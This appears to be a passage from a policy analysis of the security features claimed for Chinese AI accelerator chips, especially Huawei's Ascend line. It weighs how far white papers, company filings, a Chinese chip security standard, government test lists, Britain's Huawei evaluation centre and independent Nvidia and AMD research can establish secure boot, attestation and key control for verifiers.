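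An outsider with an ordinary card could narrow this down, since Huawei's community edition has included firmware for servers with the original 910. They could change a byte in the firmware, correct any plain checksums, and write it to the card. If the card started and ran the altered code, that unit would lack an effective check. If the card rejected the firmware, that would suggest a signature check somewhere in the process, though the cause could also be another check the outsider had overlooked. The experiment might leave the card unusable.

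A small team at Huawei built the prototype by changing how the scheduler handles tasks and which memory the host can see, without changing the hardware. Huawei could just as easily write and sign firmware that miscounts the chip's work. A verifier could detect such firmware only by checking its measurement against a list of firmware versions that someone other than Huawei had examined.

### Huawei's white paper of September 2025

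Huawei (2025) makes much broader claims in a white paper on the security of its computing products. The paper mixes products with research, describing technologies from both Huawei's business units and its research departments. At the front, Huawei warns that a customer's purchase may not include all the features described, and disclaims any warranty. The table lists the main claims about Ascend chips.

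| Huawei's claim | Ascend model named | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in root of trust supports secure boot and DICE | none | Whether a card starts with altered firmware |
| Boot firmware, HSM firmware and server-management software have passed security certification | none | Whether matching certificates exist, and for which chip |
| The chip measures its software and can attest its identity and state | none | Whether a report includes a fresh challenge and changes with the firmware |
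| The host can't read the chip's protected memory | none | Whether methods that work on an unprotected card fail |
| The chip clears its memory between users | none | Whether one job can find data left by the last |
| Obfuscation hides weights and data, at a cost of under 1 to about 5 percent in speed | none | The slowdown, but hardly the secrecy |
| Access rules confine cluster-management programs and customers' own operators | "next-generation" platform | Whether an operator can call a forbidden driver function |

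The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard method of deriving a chip's keys, similar to the H100's. If an Ascend uses DICE as intended, altered firmware gets a different key that no longer matches the old certificate.

None of the claims about hardware names a chip, so a buyer can't tell whether a 910C, a 950 or neither has the feature. Most of the tests require a card with the feature switched on and Huawei's software to run it. Reading supposedly protected memory once would refute the claim for that unit, but failing to read it would show only that those attempts failed.

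The certification claim seems the easiest to check, but its wording doesn't make clear which chip it covers. In one sentence, Huawei introduces the roots of trust in its Ascend accelerators and in the server's management controller, a small processor that monitors fans and power. Huawei then lists the certified firmware without saying which of the two it belongs to, so the certified boot code could be for either. The certificates, if public, should settle this.

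Huawei also states that Ascend servers work with standard trusted platform modules (TPMs), separate chips that record how a server started. A TPM report can show that the host started the expected software, but it isn't direct evidence about the accelerator's firmware.

Huawei says that access rules on its next-generation platform will keep customers' operators away from driver functions that could leak data or disrupt service. This implies that customers' operators can reach at least some of those functions on earlier chips. It was unclear from the driver's settings whether a customer's program could interfere with what the chip reports about itself, but this now looks like a serious possibility on older Ascend chips.

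Some of these features would work against a verifier. The obfuscation system scrambles a model's weights and inputs so that someone with high-level system access can't see the real values, and it ties the model to a particular chip. The chip's owner could use it to keep an inspector from recognising which model is running. Memory that the host can't read could also hide the model if the inspector's software runs on the host.

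### Matching the claims to a generation

The white paper is dated 18 September 2025, the same day Eric Xu announced the Ascend roadmap in Shanghai, with the 950PR due in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT in the fourth, according to 张 (2025), in *华为全联接大会*. The Ascend 960 and 970 are to follow in late 2027 and late 2028. So no customer could have bought a 950 when Huawei wrote in the present tense that Ascend chips attest their state.

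The statement, read literally, must then apply to the 910 family. But among Huawei's management interfaces, only the 950's lists a function for fetching attestation evidence. Huawei may have been describing its next product as if it were already available, or the older chips may deliver reports another way, such as through the server's management controller. The first explanation seems more likely because it explains both the timing and the change in the interface.

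Huawei's white paper does, however, describe how Celia, the company's phone assistant, sends requests to the cloud when the phone can't handle them. According to the paper, the models run inside the Ascend's "confidential computing domain", out of reach of the host's administrators. If this service was already running in September 2025, before the 950 went on sale, it must have used an Ascend chip with a working protected mode, perhaps a 950 sample or a 910 with a private version of its firmware. The paper might also be describing a plan.

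Even in this example, the phone relies on TPM-based attestation before it releases data to a cloud machine. Huawei doesn't describe the phone checking a report signed by the accelerator, which would have been an obvious step if the accelerator could already produce one.

Huawei expects confidential computing to "evolve" from single and linked servers to whole clusters and super-nodes, with encryption and device authentication built into the connections between them. 张 reports that Huawei had by then deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 super-nodes, which use the 910C. So these systems presumably lacked cluster-wide protection when they shipped. Huawei proposes Unisec, which would encrypt traffic between chips at up to terabits per second and admit only chips that had passed a measurement check. This is the dedicated hardware that GuardAIn needed, but Huawei names no Ascend model that contains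 it.

### What Huawei has published since

Huawei has followed up with more specific documents for its server processors. The white paper states that existing Arm servers lacked full hardware support for Arm's confidential-computing design, and promises a Kunpeng processor that would have it. Huawei now has a manual for such a feature on the Kunpeng 950. The feature runs virtual machines that the host can't inspect, and remote attestation lets users check that a virtual machine is running in a genuine protected environment and that nobody has tampered with it.

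The manual covers only the Kunpeng 950, which is a different chip from the Ascend 950, but it describes how to bring an attached device, such as an accelerator, into the protected environment. The white paper explains an earlier version of this idea, called CoDA, in which the server processor controls which programs can reach the device. Huawei says an advantage of CoDA is that the device doesn't have to support authentication or encryption itself.

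This is useful to a customer who wants to keep the cloud provider out, but the resulting attestation covers only the processor's side of the connection. A host could pass every check while connected to an accelerator with forged firmware. CoDA's existence also suggests that many accelerators in use at the time couldn't prove their own identity, though Huawei doesn't name Ascend among them.

Product documents can also show whether a feature is on by default. According to Kunpeng's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing*, Huawei can configure the trusted-computing features of its Kunpeng servers to suit each customer. Two servers of the same model may therefore differ in whether they measure their start-up, as happened with AMD's Platform Secure Boot. The page doesn't cover Ascend accelerators, but a verifier shouldn't assume Huawei configures them more uniformly.

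A brief search found no later Huawei statements about the security of the Ascend 950. The two attestation functions in its management interface are still the most specific public evidence about the chip's security. A manual explaining how to use them would be more useful than the whole white paper, because anyone with a card could follow the instructions.

### Other Chinese vendors

The table compares what vendors claim in public, including in the published code of Huawei and Hygon. "No public claim found" means the Huawei documents consulted don't contain the claim for that chip, but the chip may still have the feature. "Not searched" means nobody has looked through that vendor's technical documents for this comparison.

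| Vendor and chip | Secure boot | Measured boot | Attestation | Memory closed to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | research paper | research paper, wording unclear | part of a research design | working prototype only |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | no public claim found | no public claim found | no public claim found | no public claim found |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | no public claim found | no public claim found | two functions in the management interface | no public claim found |
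| Huawei Ascend, model not named | white paper | white paper | white paper | white paper |
| Hygon DCU | not searched | not searched | library for checking reports | not searched |
| Cambricon MLU | not searched | not searched | not searched | not searched |
| Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX and Enflame chips | not searched | not searched | not searched | not searched |
| Baidu Kunlunxin and Alibaba T-Head chips | not searched | not searched | not searched | not searched |

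The row for the 910B and 910C matters most to a verifier today. Neither of Huawei's documents names these chips. The prototype's chip is a generation older and was redesigned for the 910B, so the HSM that Dhar and colleagues describe may have been changed or removed. If the white paper's unnamed chip is the 950, Huawei has made no detailed public claim about the security of its most common accelerators.

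Hygon's published library is more useful to a verifier than Huawei's white paper, because someone with a DCU can run it on a real report. The library also names its accelerator and includes what is presumably Hygon's root certificate, while the white paper provides neither for Ascend.

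## What company filings, Chinese standards and certificates show

Huawei disclaimed any warranty for its security white paper, but a listed company can't do that with its annual report. On the second page of 寒武紀's *2025年年度報告* (2026), Cambricon's annual report, the directors and senior managers guarantee that the report contains no "false records, misleading statements or major omissions" and accept individual and joint legal liability for it.

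This guarantee makes a statement about secure boot in a filing better evidence than the same statement in a white paper. It does much less to make an omission useful as evidence, because an omission counts as major if it would matter to investors, and few investors would sell their shares over a chip's open debug port.

The people who review a company's filings do not examine its chips either. Cambricon's auditor gave a clean opinion on the company's accounts, but that opinion does not cover the boot ROM in its chips. Moore Threads' prospectus of 28 November 2025 carries a standard notice that decisions by the securities regulator and the exchange do not guarantee that the disclosures are true, accurate or complete.

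### Prospectuses, annual reports and question letters

Foreign analysts have far more Chinese filings to search than they did a year ago. The GPU companies Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX have listed since December 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu are preparing to spin off their chip businesses, according to *寒武紀上半年賺人民幣逾21億元 營收增幅逐季放緩*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Enflame listed on 11 September, according to Chi (2026), *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies*.

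Before a company can list on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology firms, the exchange sends it questions and publishes the answers. Enflame received its letter on 11 February 2026 and dated its reply 16 April. It worked through the questions with its sponsor (CITIC Securities), its lawyers and its accountants at KPMG. The first heading is "products and market competition". Enflame marked changes to its prospectus in a separate bold typeface, so an analyst can see which statements it altered during the review.

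Comparing a draft prospectus with the final version can also be useful. MetaX's June 2025 draft prospectus has no legal force for issuing shares and is "for advance disclosure only". If the draft had described an encryption engine and the final version left it out, MetaX's lawyers might have found the claim hard to support, or the company might have decided that it revealed too much.

Filings also contain marketing. In the draft, MetaX calls itself one of the main leading companies in China's high-performance GPU industry, which would be hard to prove false. A phrase like "hardware-level security" would carry just as little legal risk for the directors. A statement that a named chip refuses unsigned firmware would be much better evidence, because it would expose them to real liability if it were false.

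Chinese disclosure rules also let companies withhold trade secrets and state secrets. The way a chip stores its keys is a plausible trade secret, and sales to government bodies could involve state secrets. Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren have another reason to conceal their foundries. They are on the US Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, so naming a foundry in a filing could draw unwelcome attention to it. Filings may therefore be no substitute for a teardown.

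It is still unclear whether any of these companies describes a boot ROM, a security module or an encryption engine in its product chapters. The documents are public, so an analyst could start by searching them for the Chinese terms for secure boot, root of trust and state-approved ciphers. The lists of suppliers and intangible assets are also worth searching, because a company that licensed a security processor from another firm might record the licence there even if its engineers never mention the circuit. Even if the entry doesn't name the seller, the analyst would learn that the company hadn't designed the circuit alone.

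Filings help a verifier estimate how many chips exist. Cambricon produced 127,700 units in 2025 and sold 117,400, according to 陳 in *453%！寒武紀業績狂飆 2025年年收65億人民幣 首度轉虧為盈 擬分紅逾6億*. Its data-centre revenue of 6.477 billion yuan works out to about 55,000 yuan per unit sold, a plausible price for an accelerator card, so the count probably refers to data-centre products.

The reported inventory of 857,100 units is more puzzling, because it is nearly seven times the year's production. It presumably includes small, older chips, since Cambricon has sold more than a million of its MLU220 chips for devices outside data centres. A verifier who mistook the inventory for finished accelerators would suspect a large hidden stockpile, so it is important to know what such figures include.

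Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, and no exchange has made it answer questions about Ascend. It publishes an annual report voluntarily. It has also sold bonds in China since 2019, so it must publish offering documents and regular accounts. Creditors use these to judge whether Huawei can repay its debts, so they are unlikely to describe how Ascend stores keys. The most specific public commitments on accelerator security that involve Huawei are probably in a standard it helped write.

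### The Chinese standard for data-centre accelerators

The Cyber Security Association of China published T/CSAC 024—2025, *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers*, on 28 November 2025, and it took effect on 28 May 2026. Of its 19 requirements, eleven use the Chinese word for "shall" and count towards compliance. The other eight, including secure boot, use the word for "should", and a chip can fail all of them and still comply.

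The table covers the items that bear most directly on a verifier's questions.

| Feature | Compulsory? | How a tester checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | yes | Reads the manufacturer's evidence, or queries the chip with a command |
| A way to close debug ports | yes | Reviews the design and checks that the closure works |
| Authentication on debug and serial ports | yes | Tries to bypass it or guess the credentials |
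| Check on firmware upgrades | yes | Alters the firmware and tries to install it |
| Protection against older firmware | yes | Tries to install a package with a lower version number |
| Protected key storage on the chip | yes | Reviews the design, then tries to read or change the keys |
| Firmware check at power-on | no | Alters the firmware or boot code and tries to start the chip |
| Identity certificate based on a hardware root of trust | no | Requests the certificate chain and validates it |
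| Built-in root key | no | Tries to export the key, and to decrypt its data on another device |
| Protected environment for models and data | no | Tries to read its memory through the operating system or a physical probe |

The standard requires a check when firmware is upgraded but not at power-on, so a compliant chip may still run firmware its owner has altered. The normal installer might reject an altered package, but the owner could write the same firmware directly into the card's flash memory, and only a power-on check would then stop it from running. The standard also doesn't specify where the upgrade check or the version check must happen, so a script on the host might be enough to pass. A pass would therefore not settle whether the chip or only the installer enforces Huawei's rule against firmware downgrades.

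Compliant chips must also be able to recover damaged firmware. The tester cuts the power during an upgrade and checks whether the chip restores its firmware. But the test for older firmware covers only upgrades, so a chip could pass both tests while keeping an outdated copy as its backup. The backup boot area on Ascend chips could have the same gap.

The wording on secure boot is inconsistent. The requirement allows a chip that finds bad firmware either to stop or to raise an alarm, but the expected test result is that the chip can't start normally. A chip that raised an alarm and then started normally would meet the requirement but fail the test. An alarm may be enough for a data-centre operator worried about intruders. It would be of little use to a verifier checking whether the owner had altered the firmware, because the alarm would normally go to the owner.

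None of the 19 items covers full attestation. The standard's definition of a hardware root of trust includes a verifiable measurement function, but no item requires or recommends a signed report of the measurements. The closest item is the identity certificate. The tester requests the certificate chain and checks that it is valid, but doesn't make the chip sign a fresh challenge. Certificates aren't secret, so a dishonest host could pass this check by returning a copy of one from a genuine chip. A chip could meet every recommendation in the standard and still have no way to prove which firmware it runs.

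The standard also leaves open who controls the keys. The root key should already be in the chip when the customer gets it, but the standard doesn't specify whether the chip or the factory generates it, whether anyone may keep a copy, or who should issue the identity certificates. The decryption test would detect a key shared by the two tested devices, but not a factory database of unique keys.

Some of the optional tests are demanding. One checks for side-channel leaks, which let an attacker work out a key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and requires at least 100,000 measurements. Another disturbs the voltage, clock frequency or temperature during start-up at least 10,000 times to see whether the chip skips its firmware check. For both tests, the manufacturer has to supply precise trigger signals so that the tester can time the measurements or disturbances. An outsider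 with a second-hand Ascend would have to work out the timing without that help. A published report of the second test would be some of the best evidence available about whether a Chinese accelerator's secure boot is soundly built.

For cryptography, T/CSAC 024—2025 requires a chip to meet at least Level 1, the lowest of three levels, of the Chinese standard GM/T 0008—2012. The tester checks this by asking for a certificate from the testing centre of the State Cryptography Administration. Outsiders can ask for it too, and a vendor that claims to comply should be able to produce one that covers the chip in question. Asking for a certificate would also be a good way to test the white paper's claim of certified firmware.

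Another rule bars firmware with high-severity flaws that public vulnerability databases listed more than six months earlier. The rule helps buyers avoid neglected products but is less useful when a vendor encrypts its firmware.

#### Who wrote it, and whom it binds

The "T" in the number marks a group standard, which an association issues and companies may adopt voluntarily under Chinese law. Its stated purpose is to provide a technical basis for developing and using accelerators and a reference for testing and certification. A buyer could make it binding by writing it into a contract, and a ministry could require it for official purchases. The standard itself names no approved laboratory, sets up no register of compliant chips and does not require anyone to publish results, so a vendor might base a claim of compliance on its own tests.

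Twenty-three organisations, led by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, drafted the standard. Five of them design AI chips: Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and Alibaba's T-Head. Large technology buyers such as China Mobile also took part. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Hygon and Kunlunxin were not among the drafters.

Companies seldom help write a compulsory rule that their own products fail. The eleven compulsory items are therefore modest evidence that the five chip designers had, or soon expected to have, features such as unique identifiers and protected key storage. The optional items may mean that some of the five lacked secure boot in late 2025, but the drafters could also have wanted to spare smaller firms the cost or avoid excluding chips already in data centres. The text doesn't show what each company wanted.

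### Government test lists

China's government does have a testing scheme with practical consequences. On 26 May 2026 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, together with a second state body that specialises in protecting secrets, published the first list of AI chips rated "secure and reliable". Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, named nine chips from seven makers:

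- Huawei's Ascend 310 and Ascend 910
- T-Head's Zhenwu M530 and M890
- Biren's 166
- Hygon's DCU-3G
- Iluvatar CoreX's KCC-V100X
- MetaX's MXC600
- Moore Threads' PH100

All nine chips received Level I, the lowest. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* describes the scheme as an increasingly important reference for purchases by government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Vendors therefore have a strong commercial reason to apply.

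The scheme covers much more than security circuits. 聯合新聞網's *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列* reports that evaluators assess a product and its developer on core technology, security assurance and sustained development, across design, manufacturing, supply and after-sales service. 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片納入陸認證體系* traces these criteria to version 3.0 of the evaluation centre's guide. A chip could presumably earn credit because its maker controls the design and can keep supplying it, even if its secure boot were weak. This makes sense for a Chinese ministry that fears a foreign supplier might cut it off. For a foreign verifier, that control is a concern, because a Chinese company that fully controls a chip can also change its firmware.

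The evaluators aim to finish within 90 working days, or about four months. That is far too short for one microscope to image a whole accelerator die, so they must rely mainly on documents, samples and functional tests, at least some of which the vendor supplies. They may have seen boot code and key-management procedures that no outsider has seen, but none of the press accounts mentions a published test report. The public gets only the product's name, maker, level and three-year validity period. The accounts also don't explain whether a vendor has to reapply if it changes a chip's firmware during those three years.

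Even the product names are imprecise. "Ascend 910" could mean the original chip from 2019, the 910B, the 910C or all of them. A verifier couldn't apply an evaluation result to a particular card without knowing which version the evaluators examined.

Cambricon, Enflame and Kunlunxin did not appear on the May list. Their absence reveals little, because companies choose whether to submit their chips, according to an anonymous source who spoke to the South China Morning Post (relayed in Tom's Hardware, *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement*). Cambricon had appeared with Huawei in December on a separate state procurement list for AI processors.

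In a later list, an AI chip received a higher rating for the first time. 陶然 (2026) reported in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* that the Ascend 950 had reached Level II and Kunlunxin's M100 Level I. Huawei's Kunpeng 950 server processor reached Level III in the same round. The processor maker Zhaoxin (兆芯, 2026) announced its own result from that round on 21 September.

The rise from Level I for the Ascend 910 to Level II for the Ascend 950 could reflect better security features, a different foundry, the revised guide or some combination. The attestation functions in the 950's management interface suggest that its security features are better. But the higher levels also take domestic production into account. 陶然 describes the scheme's criteria, under version 4.0 of the guide, as including whether key steps of design, development and production take place in China. The 950 is probably made in China, while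 TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910B and 910C.

The gap between Huawei's two 950 chips is slightly more informative. General criteria such as after-sales service probably don't explain it, because both chips come from the same company. Huawei has published a manual for the Kunpeng 950's protected virtual machines and nothing comparable for the Ascend 950. Security features may explain part of the gap, but so may the supply risk from the Ascend's dependence on advanced memory. 陶然 suggests that Level II would allow the Ascend 950 into sensitive work such as financial risk control and government language models, but cautions that rating a chip falls far short of assessing the security of a whole cluster.

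### Patents

To obtain a patent, a company has to describe its invention in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it, so a patent can describe a boot sequence more precisely than a filing written for investors. 陳 reported that Cambricon had applied for 2,846 patents by the end of 2025 and obtained 1,734. An analyst could search them for write-once key storage, signed firmware or device certificates.

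If the search found a Cambricon patent on a boot ROM that compares a public key with a fused hash, it would show that the company's engineers had worked out such a design by the filing date. It wouldn't show that any MLU contains the circuit, because companies patent many ideas they never build and rarely name the product in the patent. The total of 2,846 applications is even weaker evidence, since most of them could concern arithmetic units or compilers.

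A patent is more useful as a guide to what to look for elsewhere. If it described three boot stages in a particular order, an analyst could look for the same stages in a firmware package, much as Gu and colleagues used Nvidia's patents to study the H100. But Chinese patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so an application covering a chip launched this autumn may still be secret.

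### What each document can answer

The entries below apply only if the document exists and an analyst can read it, which is an optimistic assumption for test reports on Chinese accelerators.

| Document | Present? | Switched on? | Soundly built? | Who holds the keys? | Same in every unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus, annual report or reply to a regulator | yes, if it names the feature and the chip | unlikely | no | unlikely | no |
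| Full test report under T/CSAC 024—2025 | yes | yes, for the tested unit | partly, if the optional attack tests were included | no | hardly |
| Government test list | no | no | no | no | no |
| Patent | only as a hint | no | occasionally, if the design itself has a flaw | occasionally, for the intended design | no |

To answer the question about keys, a vendor would have to state who generates each chip's key, whether a copy leaves the chip, and which organisation signs the certificates. It could do this without revealing its circuit designs. Investors have little reason to ask for this information, and neither the standard's tests nor the government scheme's published criteria clearly require it.

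Uniformity is harder to establish, because test reports describe samples, usually ones the vendor supplied. Even an accurate report on a well-built sample would not show whether Cambricon's other 127,000 or so units from 2025 match it.

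## What evaluators with better access could and could not establish

Some evaluators have had much better access to a foreign vendor's products than outsiders have to Ascend. British specialists read Huawei's source code for a decade, and researchers have spent years studying security features in Nvidia and AMD chips that anyone could buy. In 2025 China's internet regulator used a different kind of access when it ordered Nvidia to explain a chip it distrusted. These cases help show whether outside evidence makes Ascend look more or less secure than it is.

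### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the telecoms equipment that Huawei sold to British operators. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its programme of work and sponsored its staff for the clearance that Britain's intelligence services require. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the centre each year. Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters.

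British officials could also ask to see how Huawei developed its software. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, the NCSC asked for specific queries about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on Huawei's live development database. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of the library, some with known vulnerabilities. No outsider has published anything comparable about Ascend firmware.

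### Matching shipped software to inspected source

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the machine code that the equipment runs. Inspecting the source reveals little about the equipment unless the binary came from that source. HCSEC therefore planned to build each product from source in Banbury and compare the result with the version Huawei had released in China. The two did not have to be identical, but the NCSC expected Huawei to be able to explain any differences.

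One obstacle was that HCSEC didn't have all the source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) states that Huawei's headquarters had extracted only a subset for delivery to Britain. Huawei sent everything again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

Even with the full source, evaluators could not be sure it matched the binaries, because Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own binaries. Its build machines held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its compilers could produce different output from the same input, or optimise the code differently depending on the machine's settings. Some components with the same version number differed significantly.

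By July 2018, HCSEC and Huawei had managed a repeatable build for one of four pilot products. Eight months later, no operator had been able to install that version, because it depended on other software versions that British networks didn't have. HCSEC and the NCSC decided that effort would be better spent redesigning the build process from scratch. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) was more positive, reporting that HCSEC had matched eight builds. But it called the work "a bespoke project" rather than a normal product of Huawei's process, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep it up.

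A verifier would face the same problem with an Ascend chip, even one with perfect attestation. Suppose Huawei handed over its firmware source. The verifier would have to:

1. read the source and decide that it is acceptable;
2. build it and compare the result with the file Huawei distributes;
3. explain every difference;
4. compute the hash of Huawei's file and compare it with the hash in the chip's signed report.

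If the verifier skipped the second and third steps, the report would show only that the chip runs a file Huawei released, not that anyone has read the code in it. Any difference between two files also changes the hash, so the verifier could use the hash of its own build only if that build were identical to Huawei's file, a stricter condition than HCSEC's. An analyst who reads the published source of the Ascend driver would likewise have to check that Huawei's driver packages were built from it.

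### How the board's assurance fell

In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". The 2017 report raised the problems of incomplete source deliveries and unrepeatable builds, and the board's conclusions then changed.

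| Report | Overall assurance | Matching binaries to source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | "only limited assurance" that Britain had mitigated all the risks | one repeatable build among four pilot products |
| March 2019 | limited assurance that Britain could mitigate the risks in the long term | impractical "at any useful scale" |
| September 2020 | limited, as in 2019 | eight builds verified |
| June 2021 | no overall level in the summary, but "no overall improvement" in software quality | eight builds delivered in 2020, as expected |

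The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) also credits Huawei with fixing all the vulnerabilities HCSEC reported in 2020. Its summary omits the phrase "limited assurance", but the board still described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering, so the omission doesn't signal a return to the confidence of 2016.

Assurance fell more because of what HCSEC learned than because of any decline in Huawei's products. The British authorities had asked Huawei in 2010 to keep proper track of its code and build tools. A 2016 HCSEC paper described many of the later problems, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. In 2019 HCSEC reported significantly more vulnerabilities than in 2018, and the NCSC put this down to the centre's growing effectiveness and some badly written components. So evaluators with source code, working in Huawei's own centre, needed more than five years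 to reach the conclusion the board published in 2018.

Huawei's coding rules would have misled an outsider. The company had required its programmers to follow secure coding standards since 2013. But when HCSEC examined the software on a board in a 4G base station that handled traffic from untrusted sources, it found more than 600 calls to unsafe versions of the functions that copy memory, alongside more than 5,000 calls to safe versions. It also found in the source code that programmers had redefined some functions with "safe" in their names to call the unsafe versions.

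This suggests that outside evidence on Ascend overstates how soundly Huawei built its security features. The names `SECURE_BOOT` and `HSM` in the Ascend driver are evidence that Huawei planned such features, but the base station shows that reassuring names don't guarantee a sound implementation. The same applies to the confident descriptions in Huawei's white paper.

Outside evidence probably also makes products look more uniform than they are. In 2019 HCSEC had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Huawei claimed that they all came from one global product line, but the patches were extremely large and HCSEC's oversight board had seen no evidence for the claim. If Huawei treated large Chinese cloud companies the same way, two Ascend cards with the same model number could run quite different firmware.

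However, the British findings were about equipment such as base stations, not accelerators, and the NCSC warned that they might not carry over to other products because Huawei's development practices varied so much between product groups. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering, and that programme was due to finish in 2023, well before the Ascend 950 went on sale. The NCSC didn't believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. The British record is a good reason to discount Huawei's paperwork, but it doesn't show that any particular Ascend feature is faulty.

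### When the hardware changed

US sanctions delayed some of HCSEC's purchases of testing tools. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and later added Huawei's British subsidiary, which included HCSEC. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list. TechInsights now has the opposite problem because China has blacklisted the laboratory.

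Huawei also began replacing American components in its products. HCSEC's early analysis suggested that the centre would have to put more effort into hardware to be as confident in the modified products, which might limit how many it could examine. After Washington tightened its rules in May 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it doubted that it and HCSEC could still provide enough assurance about them. In July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from the country's 5G networks by 2027.

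After ten years of reading source code, HCSEC still needed to do more work before it could vouch for redesigned hardware. An outside analyst who understood the 910B well would have even less basis for vouching for the 950.

### Independent research on Nvidia and AMD chips

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the H100 without access to its firmware source code. They recorded the driver's traffic with the GPU, intercepted calls to the closed parts of Nvidia's software, and used Nvidia's software development kit to decode 1,588 types of command.

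Nvidia's high-level documents leave out a lot of the GPU's machinery. The three main control processors appear in diagrams, but Nvidia hardly documents what each one does or how they interact. Gu and colleagues learned from an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum that some boards carry a separate chip, made by Microchip, that helps check the GPU's first firmware. They could not find out exactly how one internal processor starts another, because this happens entirely inside the GPU.

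Outside evidence on Ascend may understate its security in this respect. If Nvidia disclosed a root of trust on some boards only in a forum post, Huawei could also have built features into the 910B that it never described publicly. The lack of public claims about such features in the 910B and 910C is therefore weak evidence that they are absent. Nvidia also has much more reason to mention them, because it sells confidential computing as a product.

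Gu and colleagues then tested whether the protections worked. They identified six routes by which data moves between the protected virtual machine on the host and the GPU. Nvidia encrypted most of the data, but some control information remained exposed, so a hostile host could observe part of the GPU's activity and possibly interfere with the order of some operations. On another route, they found that the time a transfer takes could reveal its size. They reported the findings to Nvidia. The route that ordinary programs use most runs through Nvidia's CUDA software. Because that software is closed, they could offer only "reasoned speculation" about this route.

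They gave no overall assurance level, but concluded that Nvidia's closed system, the lack of public specifications and the complexity of the design hinder comprehensive verification. Their experiments covered the movement of data. They did not report trying to forge an attestation report, so they left open whether one could be forged, which is the question that would matter most to a verifier.

The product also changed while they studied it. Their system didn't support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they tested one H100 at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Nvidia's driver suggests that the newer chips can also start one of their control processors in a different way. The findings of a careful H100 study therefore apply only partly to its successor.

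AMD's record shows how long flaws can take to appear. Nvidia's confidential mode depends on the host processor to protect the virtual machine that controls the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into that machine also defeats the GPU's protection. AMD has offered such protection for its server processors since 2016. It extended the design in 2017 and in 2020 published a version called SEV-SNP, which added checks against memory tampering. The scheme relies on the AMD Secure Processor, a dedicated security processor inside the chip.

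Gu and colleagues cite eight studies that found flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP. Google's security teams published a review of the Secure Processor in 2022, and the other seven studies date from 2024 and 2025. Researchers exploited interrupts, performance counters and the way the processor maps memory, among other things. The list is incomplete, and some of the attacks may have needed unusual conditions. But researchers were still finding serious weaknesses five years after AMD published the design, even though they could easily buy the processors and read AMD's documentation.

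The lack of published Ascend flaws is not good evidence that the chips are secure, and not only because their firmware may be encrypted. The 950 has been on sale for less than a year, and few researchers outside China can get one, so flaws like those found in AMD's chips would probably not be public yet.

### China's demand over the Nvidia H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over what it called "backdoor" risks in the chip. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted an explanation and supporting material. According to Fortune (2025), the concern was that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

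TRT World (2025) quoted the regulator's grounds, which were that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The regulator did not name the experts in the statement or describe a test of the H20. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) nevertheless said the regulator had asserted that the chip has a backdoor vulnerability, which goes further than demanding an explanation of a risk.

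Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control, according to CTV News. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to China to resume. The timing could reflect commercial or political motives, or a genuine concern that the regulator wanted answered before the chips arrived in large numbers.

The lawmakers' proposal is poor evidence for the accusation. If Nvidia's chips had already reported their location to the US government, lawmakers would have had less reason to demand the feature. The experts' claim is more relevant but ambiguous. A GPU might contain hardware that could support location checks with new firmware, or it might already run such firmware. Neither would show that someone outside the data centre can switch the chip off. Nvidia can also revoke a GPU's certificate, which a suspicious reader could call a kill switch,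 but this makes a customer's attestation check fail and leaves the chip running.

A denial that a chip has hidden functions is just as hard to check. Testers can try millions of commands without finding the one that triggers such a function. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which has many registers that Nvidia has never publicly explained. The regulator could ask Nvidia about each one, but would then have to decide whether to believe the answers. Even a clean result would cover only the firmware on the tested chip, and Nvidia can sign new firmware at any time.

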